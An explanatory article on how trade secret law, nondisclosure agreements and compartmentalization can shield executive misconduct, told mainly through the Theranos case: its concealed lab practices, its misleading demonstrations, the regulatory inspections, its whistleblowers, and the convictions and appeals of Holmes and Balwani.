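# Corporate secrecy used to hide executive wrongdoing, from Theranos to AI companies

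## Trade secrets, nondisclosure agreements and the people meant to check executives

Corporate secrecy means keeping information about a company's products, methods, finances or conduct from outsiders, and often from many people inside the company. Most of it is lawful, and much of it is necessary. United States law protects trade secrets, which are roughly information worth money because rivals do not have it. Companies guard that information with locked rooms, nondisclosure agreements and limits on what teams know about one another's work.

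Some executives have used the same means to hide their own conduct from employees, directors, investors and regulators. The best-known case is the blood-testing company Theranos. A jury found its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, guilty of four counts of fraud in January 2022. Similar questions have come up about Uber, the AI start-up nate, and the AI developers OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The legal standing of these cases varies widely, and several of the AI cases involve no finding of wrongdoing.

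### What counts as a trade secret

Federal law defines a trade secret in section 1839 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Definitions* (2021). The definition covers "all forms and types" of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information, if the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The information must also have independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and could not readily find it out by proper means.

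Proper means of learning a trade secret include independent discovery and reverse engineering, which is taking a product apart to see how it works. A trade secret is therefore a weaker right than a patent. It protects mainly against people who stole the information, bribed someone for it or broke a promise to keep quiet.

No government office examines a trade secret before a company claims one, so an executive who tells an investor that something is a trade secret is giving the company's own opinion. A patent applicant has to describe the invention to officials, who later publish the description. The owner of a trade secret treats the information as secret, and a judge looks at the claim only if a dispute arises. If a contract labels information a trade secret, the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995), an influential summary of the case law, treats that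 label as important but not necessarily conclusive evidence.

Companies have good reason to want trade secret protection, because information can cost a great deal to produce and almost nothing to copy. *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox* (Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan, 2025) gives the example of a ride-sharing firm that spends millions of dollars on an algorithm for matching riders with drivers. Copyright does not cover methods, patent law generally does not cover a bare algorithm, and an employee could download the algorithm and leave for a competitor. Firms that expected this would invest less in developing such information.

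A similar case came before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026). Three senior engineers left Comet, which makes components used in fabricating computer chips, to work for its rival XP Power. According to the court, they took thousands of confidential files and delivered complete designs and a development plan for XP's new product lines in nine days. A jury awarded Comet $40 million. In July 2026 the appeals court threw out the judgment and ordered a new trial, because the trial judge had told jurors that XP had to prove the information was readily ascertainable, when the federal statute requires Comet to prove that it was not. XP's liability is therefore undecided again, but the speed of the engineers' work gives a fair idea of how much a competitor can gain from another company's files.

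### Why precautions prove so little

The reasonable-measures condition gives even honest companies a legal reason to restrict information, which matters in every case of concealment. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act is a model law that every state except New York has adopted in some version. Its official comment, in the text published by WIPO (the World Intellectual Property Organization), lists measures that courts have accepted: telling employees that a trade secret exists, limiting access to those who need to know, and controlling who enters the plant. The American Law Institute adds nondisclosure agreements, signs and restrictive markings on documents. A company that takes none of these steps may lose its trade secret rights, so a careful lawyer will routinely recommend them.

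Courts may also treat the precautions as evidence that the information is valuable. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), which Buccafusco and colleagues quote, a federal appeals court reasoned that the more an owner spends on preventing leaks, the more he demonstrates that the secret has "real value deserving of legal protection". That inference is sensible for a chemical formula but fails for a fraud, which is also worth money to the people running it and also loses its worth once others find out. A visitor who sees badge readers, signed agreements and a laboratory closed to half the staff can conclude that management values secrecy, but cannot tell why.

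Buccafusco and colleagues describe this as a gap between private and social value. The legal tests identify information that a firm prefers to keep quiet, and a firm gains at least as much from hiding evidence of wrongdoing as from hiding harmless data. They add that judges often cannot tell a good secret from a harmful one without the kind of close analysis that outside critics want to do, and that courts and agencies often lack the resources for it.

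In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a dispute over pesticide test data that Monsanto had given to the Environmental Protection Agency, the Supreme Court wrote that a trade secret's value lies in the advantage it gives over competitors. The Court added that if publishing the data revealed harmful side effects and sales fell, the loss would come from customers valuing the pesticide less and would not count as the taking of a trade secret. On that logic, trade secret law does not protect a company's interest in hiding a defect from buyers.

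But the passage is only a footnote in a case about compensation from the government, and it is hard to apply to documents that would both help a rival and alarm a customer, as test results often would. Companies also claim trade secrecy for information that has little to do with competition. Brooklyn Law School's *Trade Secrets Trolls* identifies several cases in which companies invoked trade secret law only to withhold facts that would have made their products worth less to consumers. Graves and Katyal (2021), in *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion*, argue that the law increasingly serves as a tool for "open-ended concealment".

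### When the secret is a failure

Knowledge that a method does not work, which lawyers call negative information, can itself be a trade secret. A 1939 summary of the law excluded it by requiring that a business continuously use its secret, and nobody uses a failed method. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act dropped that requirement in 1979. Its comment gives the example of long and expensive research proving that a certain process will not work, which "could be of great value to a competitor".

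In the pesticide industry, for example, the average company screened and tested 20,000 other chemicals for every active ingredient it brought to market, according to the trial court's findings in the Monsanto case. A rival with the list of failures could skip years of work.

Courts have awarded large sums for such claims. Jones Day's *Severed Knowledge* (2025), a law firm's review of the cases, describes a $70 million verdict for CardiAQ, a developer of artificial heart valves, against its former collaborator Neovasc. The secrets were several versions of a device, none of which became the final product. Jurors saw a presentation in which Neovasc had told its shareholders that understanding what had and had not worked gave it an edge. But in 2019 a judge rejected a claim to "positive and negative learnings" as too vague. Jones Day therefore advises companies to document their failures, limit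 access to them and have employees sign nondisclosure agreements that explicitly cover them.

This is ordinary, harmless advice for a company with a working product, but not when the failed method is the product itself. Suppose a start-up has raised money for a medical device, and its engineers discover that the device gives wrong answers. Their test results may fit the definition of a trade secret about as well as a list of failed pesticides does, because the tests were expensive and rivals, who do not have the results, could save money by reading them. The results are also what an investor most needs to know. An engineer who has signed an agreement covering failures has reason to fear telling anyone, and an executive who wants to refuse a question can give trade secrecy as a respectable reason.

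Trade secret status gives the owner of information a legal right against people who wrongly take, use or reveal it, but it does not permit the owner to tell an investor that a device works when it doesn't.

### Telling people in confidence

A company can normally share a trade secret without destroying it if the recipient owes a duty of confidence, a legal obligation to keep private what one is told. The American Law Institute states this rule for employees, licensees "or others", and Buccafusco and colleagues apply it to limited disclosure to a judge or a regulatory agency. Executives sometimes explain their silence by saying that disclosure would destroy the secret. That is true of disclosure to the public and, as the U.S. Supreme Court said in the Monsanto case, to people who have no obligation to keep the information private.

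Trade secrecy is a weak excuse for withholding information from a director, a company lawyer or an auditor, since all of them ordinarily owe the company a duty of confidentiality already. An investor can take on the same duty by signing a contract. A company may reasonably insist that these people keep what they learn confidential, but that is different from withholding the information from them. IPWatchdog's *The Dark Side of Secrecy*, a defence of trade secret law written after the collapse of Theranos, makes the same point. Holmes had told investors and partners that Theranos needed secrecy. Apple is famously secretive but sells real products, and drug companies show their formulas and test data to the Food and Drug Administration in confidence.

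Trade secrets are somewhat less secure with government agencies. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal company secrets without legal authority. But the U.S. Supreme Court held that the act did not guarantee confidentiality, and by then Congress had authorized the release of most health and safety data on pesticides. A company may therefore be honestly worried about giving a regulator a formula, though it still has to supply whatever the law requires.

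### Contracts and divided teams

A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which a person promises not to reveal specified information. Its wording determines how much information it keeps from spreading beyond the people who already have it.

A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of a company, even criticism that reveals nothing confidential. A former employee bound by one could breach it by calling the management reckless, even if every fact behind the remark had already appeared in a newspaper. The need to protect inventions from competitors does little to justify such a clause, because what it protects is the company's reputation.

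Compartmentalization, also called need-to-know, means dividing work so that each person sees only the part their job requires. It takes effect earlier than either contract, because it keeps people from learning the information in the first place. It helps a company protect a valuable design, since a departing engineer knows only part of it. But the person who runs a machine may not know that the people who built it consider it broken.

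The difference affects which remedies work. A judge can refuse to enforce a contract, and federal law gives some immunity to whistleblowers, insiders who report wrongdoing or danger. Neither remedy does much for an employee who holds one piece of the evidence and does not recognize it.

### What each check on executives can see

Six groups can ordinarily catch an executive's misconduct. All of them work partly from material that executives control.

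| Group | What they normally see | What they need from executives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | Their own work, and whatever colleagues tell them | Access to other teams' results |
| Directors | Board papers, budgets and officers' presentations | A full and honest selection of what reaches the board |
| Outside auditors | Accounts, contracts and supporting records | Complete records, and signed assurances that they are complete |
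| Regulators | Filings that the law requires, and sites or records during an inspection | Truthful filings, and notice of problems that no inspector would stumble on |
| Investors | Public reports for a listed company; for a private one, whatever they negotiate | Nearly everything about an unreleased product |
| Reporters | Public records, court files and people willing to talk | Interviews, demonstrations and answers to questions |

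Directors have the most formal power to check executives. They appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, they may inspect company records for any purpose reasonably related to their job. The same law protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers report to them, so a board that trusts its chief executive may go years without inspecting the records.

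Auditors have the narrower task of checking a company's accounts. They may notice revenue recorded without a real customer, but an ordinary audit does not test whether a blood analyser or a piece of software works. No general federal rule requires private companies to be audited.

Unlike investors and reporters, regulators can compel answers, but they need the staff to study what they receive. Buccafusco and colleagues recount the history of Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew after it caused heart attacks and strokes. Merck had given the Food and Drug Administration data pointing to these risks several years before the link became public through litigation, but trade secrecy kept independent researchers from examining the data.

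Of the people meant to check executives, reporters start with the least access to information. The Freedom of Information Act lets them request documents held by federal agencies, but not a private company's own files. Until 2019, agencies generally had to release commercial information that they had required a company to submit, unless release would substantially harm its competitive position. The Supreme Court dropped that harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, narrowing reporters' access. Whether an agency can withhold the information now depends mostly on whether the company itself keeps the information private. A reporter investigating a private company therefore usually needs an insider who understands what is wrong well enough to explain it and will risk a lawsuit by doing so.

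## Theranos: divided labs and a trade-secret defence

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 to run blood tests on a few drops from a pricked finger instead of the tubes that ordinary laboratories draw from a vein. Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, her romantic partner, joined in 2009 and became president and chief operating officer. In the autumn of 2013 Theranos began testing customers of the drugstore chain Walgreens. By early 2015 it had raised hundreds of millions of dollars from investors, several of whom later testified that they had thought Theranos ran all its tests on machines it had built itself.

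### What ran on which machine

In *Order and Amended Opinion*, Judge Jacqueline Nguyen (2025) summarized the trial evidence in the Ninth Circuit's ruling on both executives' appeals. Under Holmes, Theranos developed 300 small-sample tests but ran only twelve on the Edison, the only device of its own that it used on patients. Staff ran the other patient tests on other manufacturers' machines, some modified by Theranos and others used as sold.

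The Edison's design partly explains the gap. In Nautilus' *Does Theranos Mark the Peak of the Silicon Valley Bubble*, John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who exposed the company, recalled that an engineer had bought a glue-dispensing robot and rebuilt it at a smaller size, with a pipette on the end of its arm to copy the movements of a scientist at a bench. By Carreyrou's account, the Edison could run only immunoassays, which use antibodies to detect a substance, so it could not do general chemistry tests. Theranos was also developing a more ambitious device, the minilab, but never used it on a patient's sample.

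Even the twelve tests went badly. Employees testified at both trials that the Edison consistently failed quality checks and that they told Holmes and Balwani so at the time. Colthurst, Yelovich and Volkar's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023) states that when the Walgreens service opened in September 2013, Theranos had not validated any test for patients on any version of its device. The brief argues the prosecution's side, but it cites testimony or exhibits for its claims, and the prosecution won the appeal.

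### What staff and partners could see

Holmes largely forbade employees to tell one another what they were working on, according to Vanity Fair (2016). KQED reported that Balwani made sure scientists and engineers did not discuss their work, and that job applicants went through interviews without learning what the job was. No court ruled on these press accounts, but they fit the appeals court's description of Theranos's technology as divided into chemistry, hardware and software.

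A chemist at Theranos could know that the tests were not ready. Surekha Gangakhedkar, who managed the validation of various tests and resigned in 2013, described consistent problems with successive versions of the device. Prosecutors wrote that several scientists felt compelled to leave before the launch because Theranos was about to use unreliable devices on real patients. Holmes testified that she thought Gangakhedkar was leaving for health reasons.

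Engineers were probably worse placed to judge whether the tests were accurate. They could measure whether the robot's arm moved correctly and its pipette delivered the right volume, but checking that the result matched what was in the patient's blood was the chemists' job, and engineers were not supposed to talk to the chemists.

Workers in the patient laboratory saw the most. Erika Cheung, hired straight out of college, ran samples on the Edison from October 2013 to April 2014. Before testing patients, she ran samples of known concentration to check that the machine's results fell within an acceptable range. She put the failure rate at about one in four. She also testified that Theranos ran the vast majority of patient tests on unmodified commercial machines. She therefore knew more about the business than investors who had put in tens of millions of dollars, though she probably did not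 know what Holmes was telling them.

Compartmentalization kept Theranos staff less ignorant than accounts of the company often suggest. Several employees worked out that the device was failing and told Holmes, including Cheung's colleague Tyler Shultz. The company later threatened to sue both Shultz and Cheung. The laboratory director, Adam Rosendorff, could see the work of the whole laboratory. He resigned in November 2014, saying he felt pressured to vouch for results he did not trust. Theranos replaced him with Balwani's dermatologist, Sunil Dhawan, who according to prosecutors visited the laboratory twice and worked about ten hours that year.

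Theranos's secrecy worked better on outsiders. MD+DI (2016), a trade publication, noted from Carreyrou's reporting that Walgreens agreed to invest about $50 million although Theranos had never let Walgreens staff inside a laboratory. Walgreens could, however, count how many customers in its own stores needed blood drawn from a vein. Theranos kept promising that the share would be below 10%, but according to the prosecution it never fell below 40%. In August 2014 Walgreens cut its target for 2015 from 500 stores to 200, while Holmes kept giving investors projections that assumed 900. The investors did not know about the vein draws, and neither they nor Walgreens knew about the machines.

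Outsiders with technical knowledge fared better, mostly by declining to work with Theranos or invest in it. Pfizer's representative found Theranos's answers to technical questions evasive, and Pfizer had no meaningful dealings with the company after 2008. According to KQED, a venture capitalist who tried the service had several large vials of blood drawn from his arm, and Google Ventures did not invest.

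### The draft policy of May 2012

The idea of a written secrecy policy came from Holmes. On 9 April 2012, she asked her colleague David Doyle for a short document for team leaders (Doyle and Holmes, *trade secret policy*, 2012). She wanted it to highlight extra confidentiality, "even inside a given team", around methods that solved complex problems and that Theranos would not patent. Doyle emailed her a draft on 2 May (*Trade secret policy reminder*, 2012), and that email became trial exhibit 15055.

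Doyle listed eight measures, beginning with those for buildings and computers. Theranos would check IDs, issue key cards that opened only some doors, lock its cabinets and ban unauthorized recordings. Passwords, access limits and automatic log-outs would protect its electronic records.

The next three measures were contracts. Every visitor would sign a nondisclosure agreement before entering, and an authorized person would sign another for any organization the visitor represented. Suppliers and possible partners would sign one before hearing anything confidential, and their contracts would forbid reverse engineering. Employees and consultants would sign a general agreement, then a separate one for each particularly sensitive task.

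The last three dealt with conduct. Managers would teach new employees and partners about the consequences they could face for a leak. When people left, managers would remind them of their obligations and ask them to return or destroy confidential material. Everyone would promptly report security lapses or "suspected misconduct" to management, so that Theranos could fix the problem and take legal action against anyone who had improperly used or revealed its secrets.

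The list consists mostly of the usual legal precautions, and any biotechnology company might have adopted it. Doyle did not tell anyone to deceive an investor. He was writing more than a year before the Walgreens launch, so he could hardly have been thinking of the later problem with commercial machines. The exhibit is a draft, and the email does not show whether Holmes sent it to her team leaders.

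Still, several of the measures would make a failing product harder to expose. An employee who returns or destroys every document on leaving can tell a reporter or an inspector only what they remember. A partner who has promised not to reverse engineer a device cannot open it to find out why it gives odd results. The duty to report misconduct was owed only to management, which at Theranos meant Holmes and Balwani. Doyle gave no instructions for an employee who thought the test results were wrong.

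Doyle also told team leaders that "negative information", such as "the fact that a specific method or configuration does not work", was "equally protectable". He was right about the law, and at Theranos the rule could cover every finding that a test failed on the Edison. Doyle did not mention that the company might have to disclose such a finding to a regulator, a patient or an investor.

### The demonstrations

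Employees testified at trial that when investors and other important visitors asked to see the device work, Theranos put them in a room with an Edison or a minilab and led them to believe that the machine was testing their blood. The machine was actually running what staff called a "null protocol", a routine that performed no test. Meanwhile, employees secretly tested some of the visitors' samples on other companies' analysers.

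Prosecutors said that Holmes gave Walgreens executives a misleading demonstration of this kind in August 2013, a month before the launch. They also said that when the managing partner of PFM, an investment fund, had a blood test at a Walgreens store, the staff drew his blood from a vein, and Balwani and Holmes then falsely assured him that Theranos had still run the test on its own device.

PFM made a serious attempt to check Theranos's claims. In January 2014 the fund sent two pages of questions to establish exactly what the technology could do, and Theranos answered that it had no limitations. Holmes showed the fund a minilab and said it was the machine testing patients. Such demonstrations left visitors thinking they had already checked, whereas if Theranos had refused to let PFM see a laboratory, the fund would at least have known that there was something it had not seen.

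### Holmes's explanation

Holmes testified for seven days. On the third, 23 November 2021, she explained why Theranos had used commercial machines, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Fox Business as *Elizabeth Holmes claps back against serious allegations about Theranos* (2021). She said Theranos had planned to put its own devices in drugstores, but Walgreens then asked for the testing to happen in Theranos's laboratory, and samples flooded in. Because each Theranos device could handle only one sample at a time, she said, the company bought commercial analysers that could process many at once and modified them to accept small quantities of blood.

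Holmes said that these modifications were inventions and that the company's lawyers had advised keeping them secret. "If we disclosed that information, we would lose trade secret protection," she told jurors (Cohen, 2021, *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes owns key allegations during testimony in criminal trial*). She feared that Siemens, which made some of the analysers and had more engineers and far more money, could easily copy the work. Fortune's *Theranos founder testifies her deception was for legitimate business reasons* quotes her saying that secrecy would give Theranos "the chance to profit off that invention". She acknowledged that she had not explicitly told investors or Walgreens about the machines, but said that Theranos did tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about the move to laboratory testing.

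Parts of the trade-secret defence are reasonable. Theranos did modify some machines, and a method for running tiny samples on a standard analyser could well meet the legal definition of a trade secret. Siemens would have been well placed to use the method, and a small company that published it could have lost its advantage within months.

### Where the explanation fails

The trade-secret defence does not explain why Holmes hid the commercial machines from Walgreens. She could have told the company in confidence, under the kind of nondisclosure agreement that Doyle's draft required of partners. Holmes's account of the FDA shows that she understood the difference between telling someone in confidence and telling the public. She could also have withheld the engineering details and told investors only that most tests ran on commercial machines. If that fact had leaked, Siemens might have learned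 something from it, but much less than from the method.

The trade-secret defence is weaker for the unmodified machines. If Cheung was right that the vast majority of patient tests were run on unmodified Siemens machines, most of the testing that Holmes concealed involved no invention for Siemens to steal.

Holmes's claim that Theranos bought the machines to handle a flood of samples is also doubtful. That would explain why it needed faster equipment, but not why the Edison ran only twelve kinds of test or why, as prosecutors said, none of those tests had been ready at the launch. A former Walgreens official also disputed her story, telling the Wall Street Journal that the companies moved testing out of the stores after Walgreens's lawyers rejected Theranos's theory that it could use its devices there without regulatory oversight.

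Holmes did more than stay silent. Prosecutors said that she told a Fortune reporter in 2014 that Theranos did not buy analysers from other companies, and then sent the article to investors. In 2015, days after the Journal's first article, she told a conference that Theranos had "never used commercially available lab equipment for finger-stick based tests". On a generous reading, the conference statement could be defended on the grounds that a modified analyser is no longer commercially available equipment. That argument does not apply to what she told Fortune, since Theranos had to buy the analysers before it could modify them.

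A private message from Balwani suggests another motive. In the spring of 2015, while Carreyrou was investigating, Balwani wrote to Holmes that they should think about telling people that Theranos had a large reference laboratory, and added, "This will shock people." He seems to have worried about how the public would react, and he was apparently willing to consider disclosing what Holmes later called too dangerous to reveal. However, prosecutors chose the excerpt, and a few words in a text message can mislead.

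Theranos also gave investors false revenue figures, which were unrelated to Siemens. The company lost $57 million in 2012 and $92 million in 2013, with no revenue in either year. In November 2013 Balwani told Holmes that it had $15 million left, while it was spending up to $2 million a week. The next month, according to prosecutors, Holmes told PFM that Theranos had earned more than $200 million from military and pharmaceutical projects. The true total was roughly $10 million, nearly all of it from drug companies. Late in 2014 she was showing investors a revenue forecast of $140 million for that year, but the company earned $150,000.

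Holmes had a partial defence on the forecasts, because Balwani ran the financial model and had told the Securities and Exchange Commission that, to the best of his knowledge, she never edited it. The trial judge kept that statement from the jury, and the appeals court upheld that decision. But prosecutors presented evidence that the head of finance sent Holmes weekly updates, so she had the information to know the totals were impossible.

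Trade secrecy also does not explain why Holmes put the logos of Pfizer, Schering-Plough and GlaxoSmithKline on reports favourable to Theranos, which she admitted doing. She told Walgreens that the reports were independent validation by the drug companies. Representatives of the companies testified that they had not validated the technology or approved the use of their logos. Holmes told jurors that Theranos had done the work in partnership with the companies and that she had wanted to convey this, but that she wished she had done it differently.

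Secrecy made these reports more persuasive. Investors could not inspect the laboratory and had no published data, so an outside endorsement was the best evidence they could get. Daniel Mosley, a lawyer who invested in 2014, wrote that the most extensive evidence he had received of the technology's reliability was a report "prepared by Pfizer", but Theranos had written that report.

### What the board knew

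Holmes also told jurors that she had met with the entire board, asked how to handle the modified machines and been assured that secrecy was the right course, Courthouse News reported. The board included two former secretaries of state, Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, who was Tyler Shultz's grandfather. Sam Nunn, another director and former senator, had sat on the board of Coca-Cola. Liedtke (2021), in *What Elizabeth Holmes had to say at her trial*, noted that she cited Nunn's experience there as a sign that he understood trade secrets, since Coca-Cola's formula is perhaps the most famous one in business.

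James Mattis, a Marine general, joined the Theranos board after leaving his military command in 2013. He testified that he and other directors were surprised to learn in 2015 that the company was using competitors' equipment, according to Dark Daily, a laboratory-industry publication. He told jurors that he eventually no longer knew what to believe about Theranos.

No verdict settles this contradiction. If Holmes was right, the directors approved hiding from investors the fact that mattered most to the value of their shares. Mattis may have missed the discussion, since he joined around the time Theranos adopted the machines. Holmes may also have told the board about a clever modification to some laboratory equipment without mentioning that the company's own device could run only twelve tests. Directors could then have approved the modification in good faith and still been astonished to learn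 how little the device could do. None of these four men had made a career in laboratory testing, and they depended on management to tell them what questions to ask.

Theranos's directors also had limited power over Holmes. Balwani was one of them, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2021) noted before trial. Holmes was both chief executive and controlling shareholder, and a controlling shareholder can normally choose and replace directors. When the prosecutor Robert Leach questioned her, she accepted that she had by far the most power at Theranos. He asked whether the buck stopped with her, and she answered, "I felt that." The other directors could still have demanded records, questioned Rosendorff or resigned, but they could not outvote her as shareholders.

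### Verdicts, sentences and appeals

The judge ordered separate trials for Holmes and Balwani because Holmes accused Balwani of abuse, which he denies. The jury in Holmes's trial reached its verdict in January 2022, and a different jury convicted Balwani on every count later that year.

| Charge | Holmes | Balwani |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conspiracy to defraud investors (count 1) | Guilty | Guilty |
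| Fraud on three investors who bought shares in late 2013 (counts 3–5) | No verdict | Guilty |
| Fraud on PFM, RDV and Mosley, who invested in 2014 (counts 6–8) | Guilty | Guilty |
| Conspiracy to defraud patients (count 2) | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Fraud on one patient (count 9) | Dismissed during trial | Guilty |
| Fraud on patients (counts 10–12) | Not guilty | Guilty |

RDV, an investment company, lost $100 million. Three of the four counts on which the jury convicted Holmes concern investors who put in money after the Walgreens launch, when Theranos was already using commercial machines to test patients.

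The juries had to decide whether each defendant had intended to defraud the people named in the charges, not whether the modified machines were a trade secret. Prosecutors offered seven kinds of misrepresentation as proof. Holmes's argument about Siemens bears on two of them at most, the use of other companies' machines and the demonstrations. The other five concerned the device's abilities, the company's finances, the Walgreens partnership, the work for the military and the drug companies' supposed validation. A juror could have believed her account of Siemens and still convicted her over the revenue figures or the use of drug companies' logos. Her conviction on four counts therefore does not show what jurors thought of the trade-secret explanation.

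The judge sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155, and ordered them jointly to repay $452 million. Their appeals focused mainly on testimony by former laboratory staff rather than on trade secrets. The staff had given scientific opinions at trial without the court first qualifying them as experts. The Ninth Circuit agreed that some of the testimony was expert opinion, but called any error harmless, partly because the witnesses had the necessary expertise and partly because prosecutors had proof of so many other misrepresentations.

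The court upheld both convictions in February 2025 and amended its opinion on 22 December 2025, changing its reasoning on one point. An investor, John Bryan Tolbert, had testified at Balwani's trial that Holmes said on a 2013 call that Theranos devices were on medical evacuation helicopters. A recording showed that she never explicitly said so. In the original opinion, *USA v. Holmes* (2025), Nguyen treated Tolbert's testimony as only a mistaken recollection. In the amended opinion, she assumed, without deciding, that prosecutors had a duty to correct the testimony, but found no effect on Balwani's substantial rights because at least two other witnesses had testified similarly.

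Balwani took that issue to the Supreme Court, arguing that the Ninth Circuit had used the wrong standard to review the uncorrected testimony (Law360, *Balwani Takes Theranos Conviction Challenge To Justices*). He filed the petition on 21 May 2026, and the government waived its right to respond (U.S. Supreme Court, *Ramesh Sunny Balwani, Petitioner v. United States*, 2026). The justices declined to hear the case in October 2026 (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*). Holmes remains in prison, but officials have reportedly approved her move to a halfway house in August 2027 (Faheid, *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year*, 2026).

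## Theranos: inspectors, former staff and exposure

For almost two years after the Walgreens launch, no federal official examined the machines Theranos had built. The Verge's *Theranos' proprietary tech wasn't vetted by federal inspectors for two years* (2015) showed this from government records and attributed it partly to how Theranos had classified its products. The company sold its tests as "lab-developed tests", which did not need the FDA's advance approval. That category was meant for research hospitals that adapt commercial tests to their own patients. Theranos also registered the nanotainer, its tiny tube for finger-prick blood, as a low-risk device that the FDA did not have to inspect.

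That left the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees blood-testing laboratories. It is supposed to make sure that laboratories check the accuracy of every test they perform on patients.

### The inspection of December 2013

Inspectors visited the Theranos laboratory in December 2013, about three months after the Walgreens launch. Theranos kept its Edisons in a part of the laboratory called Normandy, separate from the analysers it had bought from other companies. According to a Wall Street Journal report that The Verge summarized, people who worked in Normandy were told not to enter or leave during the visit. The inspectors toured the section that held the other companies' analysers and did not see an Edison.

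Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory director at the time, supported part of this account. He testified that Balwani had ordered that nobody go in or out of Normandy on days when regulators came, Mountain View Voice reported. Holmes's lawyer, Lance Wade, then showed jurors an email in which Holmes discussed the "path" the auditors would take and how to "avoid areas that cannot be accessed". An employee had replied that staff would cover the bulletin boards with paper. When Wade presented all this as an effort to protect trade secrets, Rosendorff answered, "Who would pin trade secrets to a bulletin board?"

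Colthurst and colleagues wrote in the government's appeal brief that Holmes deceived regulators by choosing an inspection route that included only other companies' machines. But this is the prosecution's claim, made in a footnote, and neither jury had to decide whether anyone had misled an inspector.

Rosendorff's other answers also make the episode less clear-cut. He agreed that he had always been transparent with the inspectors, that he "didn't hide" Normandy and that he would have shown it to them if they had asked. He said the laboratory received a clean bill of health, with only minor deficiencies. The Verge's *Government says theranos lab poses immediate threat to public safety* reported that at least ten tests fell short of the required standards in that inspection, though Theranos said none of the problems had affected a patient's sample.

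Reports differ on who the inspectors worked for. MassDevice named the California Department of Public Health, while The Verge and the Journal named CMS. Both may be right, since state agencies carry out many laboratory inspections for CMS.

### Why the records do not mention the Edison

The Verge obtained the inspection documents from CMS and found no reference to Theranos's own technology. An agency spokesperson explained in an email, "CMS did not inspect the Theranos proprietary technology." CMS declined to elaborate.

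Laboratory inspectors told The Verge that they normally skip equipment marked for research because it does not produce results for patients. That would have justified skipping the Edison if Theranos had still been developing it, but Erika Cheung was running patients' samples on it that same month. The inspectors who visited Theranos may have assumed that the device was experimental, but they had reason to ask, because Theranos and Walgreens had promoted the miniature technology in a joint press release three months earlier.

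Theranos denied keeping anything from the agency. Its spokesperson said the company had "proactively briefed" CMS staff several times and let them review validation reports, in which a laboratory shows that a test is accurate enough to use. She also pointed to a passage on "alternative assessment procedures" in the December 2013 report. In these procedures, Theranos ran a blood sample on a commercial machine and on one of its own, then compared the results. The passage does not mention the company's inventions, and no outsider took part in the comparison.

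Laboratories usually have their accuracy checked through proficiency testing, in which an outside organization supplies the samples. Mark Pandori, another former laboratory director, testified at Balwani's trial that Theranos ran its proficiency tests on other companies' machines while it ran patients' samples on its own. The results would therefore have shown a regulator how accurate the commercial machines were, but not how accurate Theranos's were. Nguyen wrote in the appeals court's ruling that Pandori saw significant differences when staff ran the same tests on both.

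Wade showed jurors an internal quality-control presentation that listed issues with only 11 of more than 600 tests in the first quarter of 2014. Rosendorff agreed that the presentation contained those figures, but he remembered far more failures and thought that "something was not squaring up".

An inspector who visited Normandy in December 2013 would probably have found at least one serious problem. In *Proposed Sanctions* (2016), a letter to the company's owners, CMS noted that it had cited the laboratory for having no quality-control procedure for the Edison before 15 May 2014. Theranos showed that it had run checks before that date, but not what rules it had used to decide how many to run or what counted as a pass.

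### What Shultz and Cheung reported inside the company

Tyler Shultz started at Theranos on the team that validated new tests. In a talk reported by The Texas Lawbook, he recalled that his colleagues had never seen the device, and that just after the launch a manager told them they had "zero tests" validated on the Theranos platform. Prosecutors later said the same about the launch. Shultz also objected that Theranos routinely dropped outliers from its validation reports. A laboratory may legitimately exclude outliers under a rule set beforehand, but choosing which values to drop afterwards can make an erratic machine look consistent.

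Shultz took this to Holmes. She sent him to the vice-president in charge of biostatistics, who told him that later tests had cleared up the ambiguous results, according to KQED. Shultz then emailed his concerns to Holmes. Balwani replied that he had spent so much time on the matter only "because you are Mr. Shultz's grandson". Shultz resigned the same day, according to Techdirt's *Theranos's Insane Campaign To Punish Whistleblower* (2016), which drew on the Journal's reporting.

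Cheung saw a similar practice at a later stage, in the checks that staff ran before testing patients. She testified that employees frequently deleted up to two of the six data points in a check to get the result they wanted (BioSpace's *Elizabeth Holmes Trial*). Prosecutors wrote that both she and Shultz had raised the quality-control problems with Holmes by early 2014. Holmes's lawyer stressed how far removed a junior laboratory associate was from the chief executive, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021). That is a fair point about Cheung, but it does little to discount Shultz's email, which he sent directly to Holmes.

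Over dinner, the two also told George Shultz, a board member and Tyler's grandfather, that what he was hearing from Holmes did not match what was happening in the laboratory, MassDevice reported. He was not persuaded, according to Michigan Public (2022).

This was probably the best chance anyone had to stop the testing early. As a director, George Shultz could ask for company records, and two first-hand witnesses could have told him which ones to request. His failure to act is easy to understand, since he was weighing the word of two very junior employees, one of them his grandson, against that of a founder he admired. But requesting one month of quality-control data would have taken him almost no effort.

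### Complaints, threats and surveillance

Shultz complained to New York State regulators under an alias, and Cheung complained to federal regulators. The Journal's first article on Theranos mentions an employee's complaint, which may well have been Shultz's, that the company had failed to report test results casting doubt on the Edison's precision.

When Holmes and Balwani learned in the spring of 2015 that Carreyrou was investigating, they tried to arrange a finger-prick test for him and to identify his sources. By May, Balwani had named Tyler Shultz, Cheung and Rosendorff in a message to Holmes, who answered, "I know." According to prosecutors, she then tried to silence all three with threats of lawsuits and tried to stop the Journal from publishing. Holmes admitted on the witness stand that she had been "aggressive" and said she regretted it.

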